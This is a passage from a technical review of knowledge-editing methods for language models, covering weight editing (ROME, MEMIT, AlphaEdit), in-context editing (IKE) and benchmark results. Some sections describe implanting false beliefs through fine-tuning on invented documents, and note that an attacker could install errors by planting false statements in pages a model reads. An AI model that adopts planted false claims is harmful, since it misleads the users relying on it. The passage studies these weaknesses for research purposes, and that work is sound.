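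Another danger is that the reference answer used for an edit can be wrong, as in one of the paper's own examples. When asked what places make up New England, the model answered "Maine", which is one of the six New England states. The edit changed this to the reference answer, "Europe", and the paper lists the change as a successful update. Dai and colleagues had selected questions on which the model disagreed with the reference answers. A more reliable editing method would install such errors more reliably. CaliNet faces the same risk, since it takes its corrections from T-REx.

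### Rewriting the weights: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Much later research changed the existing weights instead. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewrites the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the update in a simplified form:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

When the input is the key k, the new matrix returns exactly the desired value v. For any other key q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (k · q)/(k · k). If q is at right angles to k, the shift is zero. If the overlap, (k · q)/(k · k), is a tenth, the output for the other fact shifts by a tenth of the change made at k. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends this calculation to many successive edits and traces the failure of those edits to such overlaps, which appear in a wide range of real models.

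MEMIT, from the same group, calculates an update for many facts at once and spreads it over several layers, but it has no rule to prevent leaks either. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds one by taking a sample of facts to preserve and removing from each update any part that would act on their keys. In theory, the layer's output for those facts then can't change, but the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample.

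Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 99% of edits took effect and 93% carried over to paraphrases, but specificity still fell from 89% to 69%, close to the drop in the original paper. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so random guessing would score 50%.

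| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

GPT-J's recovery is strange because damage should accumulate, and Suresh and Hariharan can't rule out a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's decline on other tasks is clearer. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and after about 5,000 edits the model also became worse at identifying which requests to refuse. On two newer designs, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, AlphaEdit failed even at 2,000 edits.

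### Realistic tests and long series of edits

High scores for editing also depend on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from real questions that a model had answered wrongly, then edited in the right answers one at a time. Six methods fixed only 38.5% of the errors on average in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, although papers had reported around 96%.

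The usual tests had helped the models by supplying the correct answer word by word as they produced it, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest, and by cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut-off, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was 9.3% for every method except a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%.

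Yang and colleagues group CaliNet with GRACE and *WISE* (2024), which also store edits in added parameters. After 1,000 edits, GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory, got only 6% to 20% right, depending on the model.

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge editing with more than 500,000 questions based on real changes to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits.

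LoRA, a simpler relative of CaliNet, kept working for longer. It trains small extra matrices while the original weights stay frozen. On its own, it worked for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined. When the researchers blended each new set of matrices with the earlier ones, it continued to add facts throughout the series. Looking up stored facts when a question was asked was even more accurate, but answering took up to twice as long.

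*UltraEdit* (2025) claims steady performance over 2 million edits by adjusting for how each edit changes the model. But the team had another language model judge full answers on only one smaller dataset, so the 2-million-edit result appears to rest on the kind of automatic score that Yang and colleagues found to be inflated. *MEMOIR* (2025) returns to an added memory. It spreads each edit over a small part of that memory and activates the relevant part only when a question seems to concern an edit. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) retrieves the edits that a question needs. The last two designs address a weakness of CaliNet, whose module runs on every input.

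### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

A model can give the new answer to a direct question without using the fact anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, and tried to persuade it that the claim was false.

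AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all of these tests, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had to split detailed stories into single-sentence edits. Putting the fact in the prompt worked for related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks that treated the fact as true, had the strongest effect. The model usually defended the claim through four rounds of debate. It was less firm about blatantly false claims. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it.

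Correcting an error may be easier than implanting one, since a true fact fits better with the rest of what the model has learned. But the experiment is still relevant to CaliNet, which learns each fact from a handful of paraphrased sentences. Fine-tuning on varied documents gave much better generalization than fine-tuning on paraphrases of the same description.

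## Correcting facts through the prompt: in-context knowledge editing

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) changes only the prompt, whereas CaliNet, the Neural Knowledge Bank and the weight-editing methods all add or change parameters. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model would adopt a new fact from its prompt alone.

### In-context learning

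In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a user can get a model to sort film reviews by writing a few reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then adding a new review without a label. The model continues the pattern by supplying the label. Its parameters stay the same, and the examples affect only the probabilities it computes for this prompt.

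Given a question x, a language model computes P(y | x), the probability of an answer y. IKE adds a new fact f and a set of examples C to the prompt, so the model computes P(y | x, f, C) instead.

A user could also state the new fact without the examples, but the model may then apply it too widely. For example, if the prompt opens with the claim that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English, the model may also give English as Montesquieu's native language. IKE's examples are meant to show the model when a new fact applies and when it doesn't.

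### Building an IKE prompt

Each example consists of a new fact, a question about that fact or something else, and the answer the model should give. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the three types with the composer Sylvano Bussotti, who plays opera in the data and jazz in the new fact.

| Type | Question | Answer | What the example teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play | jazz | Repeat the new fact when the wording is the same |
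| Update | Sylvano Bussotti performs | jazz | Use the new fact in other wordings |
| Retain | The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is | violin | Ignore the new fact when the question is about something else |

(The violin is not a genre, but the example only has to show an answer staying as it was.)

A full prompt has 32 examples: 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain. A small separate model turns each candidate fact, together with its old and new answers, into a vector. The retriever picks the candidates whose vectors are closest to that of the fact being edited. For the Darrieux edit, most of the examples would probably be about other people's languages. The new fact and the question follow the examples, and the question might be an unfinished sentence such as "Danielle Darrieux, a native".

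### Results on CounterFact

The main test was CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits that Kevin Meng and colleagues had published with ROME. Zheng and colleagues tested IKE on the first 2,000 and drew their examples from the rest.

An edit takes effect if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The testers check this for the original question and for paraphrases. They also ask about "neighbors", which are other subjects with the same original answer, and here the old answer should stay ahead. After the Darrieux edit, French should still beat English for Montesquieu. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, so one low percentage pulls it down sharply. These are the results for GPT-J:

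| Method | Overall | Original question | Paraphrases | Neighbors preserved | Neighbor margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.0 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.7 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | −48.6 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| New fact alone | 63.3 | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | −2.8 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 35.2 |

Stating only the new fact in the prompt changed nearly every target answer but preserved only 37.9% of the answers about neighboring facts. Adding IKE's examples roughly doubled that share, bringing it close to ROME's.

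The paper reports a 30-point gain in specificity over ROME, measured by the margin in the last column. This margin is the old answer's probability minus the new answer's, in percentage points, averaged over the neighbors. But ROME preserves a slightly larger share of the neighbors.

It is also debatable whether IKE's margin of 35.2 is good specificity. The paper defines specificity as keeping predictions on unrelated prompts close to the original ones, and ROME's margin of 5.0 is much closer to the unedited model's 7.4. IKE may have raised the margin by putting the right answer in the prompt. Its retriever takes the old answer into account, so many retain examples for the Darrieux edit may have "French" as their answer, which is also the right answer for every neighbor. The share of neighbors preserved fell to 45.0% when the team chose examples at random, which fits this explanation, although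 similar examples may also be better at showing where a fact stops applying.

The retain examples mattered most. Without them, the share of neighbors preserved fell to 11.5%, about the same as with fine-tuning. Without the update examples, success on paraphrases fell from 95.2% to 73.8%, but the share of neighbors preserved rose to 83.4%. The copy examples made little difference. With only four examples in total, the overall score was still 81.5.

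IKE worked better on larger models. On OPT-175B it scored 94.1 overall and preserved 85.1% of the neighbors, compared with 86.9% for the unedited model. Stating the fact alone scored only 58.1, so the model's size didn't solve overuse by itself. The team considered that ROME would take too much compute to run on OPT-175B, so they didn't directly compare the two methods at that scale.

### Side effects and old facts

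Zheng and colleagues also checked whether an edit affects answers to other questions about the same subject. They used CKA, which compares an answer's probability under the true relation with its probability under false ones. If the Darrieux edit made "English" more likely in any sentence about her, the score would fall towards 1.

With the threshold at 1.1, the False Rate was 24.1% for ROME and 1.7% for IKE. At the usual threshold of 1, every method was below 1%, so most of ROME's failures had scores between 1 and 1.1. A prompt with only the new fact did slightly better than IKE at 1.1, with a False Rate of 1.0%. IKE's advantage over ROME therefore seems to come from putting the new fact in the prompt, not from the 32 examples.

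In another test, the team counted an original fact as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half after the edit. This happened to 99.3% of facts with ROME and 50.5% with IKE. "Forgotten" means something different for each method because ROME changes the model's parameters, whereas IKE suppresses the old answer only while the edit is in the prompt.

In the third test, the team edited in a series of dated facts, such as the American presidents of 2010, 2017 and 2021, and then asked the model about the earliest. With IKE, the right answer kept 88.0% of the probability it had after the first edit, compared with 0.08% with ROME. But IKE leaves all the dated facts in the prompt, where the model can copy the answer. The result therefore shows that later facts don't interfere much with the use of earlier ones, which is weaker than showing that the model retains them.

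Whether the old fact should survive depends on why it needed changing. Erasing an outdated fact does harm, because it is still needed to answer questions about the past. A false fact has no such use, and any probability left on it could let the error return. Zheng and colleagues accept that correcting a prediction requires erasing the original. For false facts, then, ROME's 99.3% is close to ideal and IKE's 50.5% is a fault.

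### What success on CounterFact means

CounterFact mostly replaces true facts with false ones. For example, it replaces Darrieux's actual mother tongue, French, with a false one. False targets are useful because a model is unlikely to prefer them beforehand, so researchers can credit a new answer to the edit.

However, a high score shows only that an edit controlled the model's answers, not that those answers are true. One of the paper's successful edits made Islam the official religion of Edwin of Northumbria, a seventh-century English king who converted to Christianity. GPT-J then wrote that Edwin had "a deep respect for the Prophet Muhammad".

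IKE can thus install errors, as other editing methods can, and in one respect it is easier to misuse than weight editing. An attacker needs access to the model's parameters to edit its weights, but can edit through the prompt by getting a false statement into a web page or document that the model will be given. However, people can read the claims in a prompt but not those encoded in a changed weight matrix.

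### From one correction to a searchable store

An IKE correction works only while it is in the prompt. If a developer leaves it out of the next conversation, the model gives its old answer again. The prompts are also long. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) reports an average of 959 tokens per edit, so a thousand edits would take nearly a million tokens.

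Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the corrections in an external store and retrieving only those relevant to the question. This would also reduce overuse, because a good retriever would not fetch the Darrieux fact for a question about Montesquieu. But if the retriever misses a correction, the model repeats its original error.

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt, already works like this, and so does web search in current chatbots. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieval is meant to supplement a model's knowledge, whereas IKE is meant to overwrite a particular fact and leave the rest unchanged. When the correction is true, the two methods differ little, since both give the model the right answer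 as text.

Retrieved text is usually messier than a CounterFact sentence. In 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-sentence fact with a longer Wikipedia passage, altered to contain the new answer. IKE then succeeded on 75% of the target questions, compared with 65% for the passage alone.

Even so, a simple retrieval baseline beat all the parameter-editing methods in every condition tested by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They varied the number of edits and the complexity of the facts, and tested mathematical reasoning as well as recall. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing earlier studies in which changing parameters gave more stable results than prompting. Ren and colleagues' comparison is more persuasive on this point because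 it also measures the damage that edits do to a model's other abilities.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Correcting a fact through the prompt works only if the model follows the prompt over what it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares two earlier studies of how often this happens. Models ignored text that contradicted their training about 47% of the time in a 2021 study, but followed such text about 96% of the time in a 2024 study. He attributes the gap to the quality of the text. The 2021 study swapped one name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage no longer fit the new name, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

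Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, each with one confident sentence that contained a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the wrong sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the contradicting sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

The subject's popularity also mattered in this second version. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects but only 53.8% for popular ones. Common misconceptions might resist correction in the same way, since they appear often in training data, but the experiment didn't test that.

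Instructions had a large effect on how often the models followed the false sentence. They followed it almost every time when instructed to use only the document, and still did so in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge.

Models also seem to write from the data they are given even when they could recognize it as false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), texts based on false data about Czech and Slovak subjects scored only 0.05 points lower, on a scale of 1 to 5, than texts based on true data. Another language model, Kimi K3, scored the texts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, but still small.

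Researchers have had limited success finding a part of the model that controls whether it uses the prompt or its learned facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. Some heads favor the prompt and others favor learned facts, but they can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

These results are encouraging for correcting models through their prompts, but less so for search, because Claude and GPT-5.5 readily followed sentences that were false.

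### Logical consequences and real errors

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits that tests portability, meaning whether dependent facts change along with the edited one. After an edit changes who someone's mother is, for example, a test question may be about that person's siblings. The paper compared weight editing with a plain prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, without IKE's examples.

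The plain prompt had the best average results, beating ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The averages cover several kinds of question, including some that test whether unrelated facts about the same subject stayed the same. Inferring new facts by logical rules remained difficult. GPT-3 with the plain prompt got only 31.0% of these questions right for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer.

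The two methods also failed differently. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, the model answered with something like "unknown" 71% of the time when corrected through the prompt, and 45% of the time when edited with ROME. With ROME, it more often gave a wrong answer or unrelated text, which for most uses is more harmful than answering "unknown".

RippleEdits shares some of CounterFact's weakness because it includes many invented facts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, used models' actual errors instead. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a set of questions based on Wikidata, kept the ones each model got wrong, and tested seven editing methods on about 2,000 errors per model. For example, when asked for OpenAI's chief scientist, a model might answer Ilya Sutskever, and the edit would change this to Jakub Pachocki.

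The prompt method, which again gave the model the new fact without examples, corrected more errors than every other method except GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory. The prompt method was the only one that clearly improved answers to reworded questions, and GRACE did worse on them than the unedited model. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born, most of the other methods made the answers worse, and the prompt method helped only marginally. Its specificity was moderate, with about 60% of Llama 3's answers to other questions about the same subject staying the same.

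Corrections made in the prompt held up poorly when the user objected. After each correction, the researchers told the model up to ten times that its answer was wrong and counted how often it still gave the new fact. On Llama 3 and Mistral, facts that ROME and MEMIT had written into the weights held up well, but facts in the prompt did not. Slocum and colleagues saw the same weakness when they put false claims in the prompt. An insistent user can therefore bring back an error that the prompt had corrected, although the same weakness is useful when the claim in the prompt is false.

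### Shorter prompts and trained retrievers

Two papers from 2026 try to fix IKE's main practical problems, the length of its prompts and its fixed mix of examples.

Youssef and colleagues replaced the 32 examples with "persuasion tokens", artificial tokens placed before and after the new fact. Training changes only these tokens' vectors. It pushes the model to answer the edited question and its paraphrases as it would with the full IKE prompt, and to answer questions about neighbors as it would with no edit.

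On CounterFact, the tokens scored 92.4 overall with GPT-J, compared with 90.0 for IKE, and 95.8 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 94.0. They cut the average prompt from 959 tokens to 58 and the time per edit from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training took about 15.5 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the faster edits make up for that time after roughly 398,000 queries. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so users who can only send text to a model can't use it, though they could still use ordinary IKE.

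Putting many edits in one prompt remains a problem. When the team added 100 other edits, Llama 3 still gave the new answer nearly every time, but the share of neighbors preserved fell from 90.2% to 74.8%. Youssef and colleagues also warn that shorter editing prompts could make prompt injection easier, where an attacker slips unwanted text into a model's input.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues propose MO-IKE, which keeps the examples but trains a retriever to choose them. The retriever adds copy, update or retain examples one at a time and decides when to stop. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the retriever using a reward of one point if the edit works, minus one if the paraphrase fails and minus one if a neighbor's answer changes. An earlier method, DR-IKE, rewarded only successful edits, and its retriever learned to discard the retain examples.

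With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the overall score was 63.9 for IKE, 54.9 for DR-IKE and 73.5 for MO-IKE. MO-IKE preserved 57.7% of the neighbors, while DR-IKE preserved 34.7%. On the newer Qwen3-4B, IKE succeeded on 98.7% of edits and 94.7% of paraphrases but preserved only 46.3% of the neighbors. MO-IKE raised this to 53.0%. IKE's scores here are far below those Youssef and colleagues report, but the two teams used different models and set-ups.

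The paper's worked example also suggests that the retain examples may raise measured specificity partly by repeating the expected answer. The edit changes a Russian speaker's language to French, and two of the retain examples state that Roger Vitrac and Christophe Moreau spoke Russian. Vitrac was a French playwright and Moreau is a French cyclist, so these examples don't preserve any true fact, but they put the word "Russian" back into the prompt, and "Russian" is the right answer to the question that tests specificity.

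On UniEdit, a collection of 311,000 edits from many subject areas, MO-IKE scored 24.5 overall and IKE scored 19.6. MO-IKE made 51.3% of the tested edits successfully but preserved only 14.3% of the neighbors.
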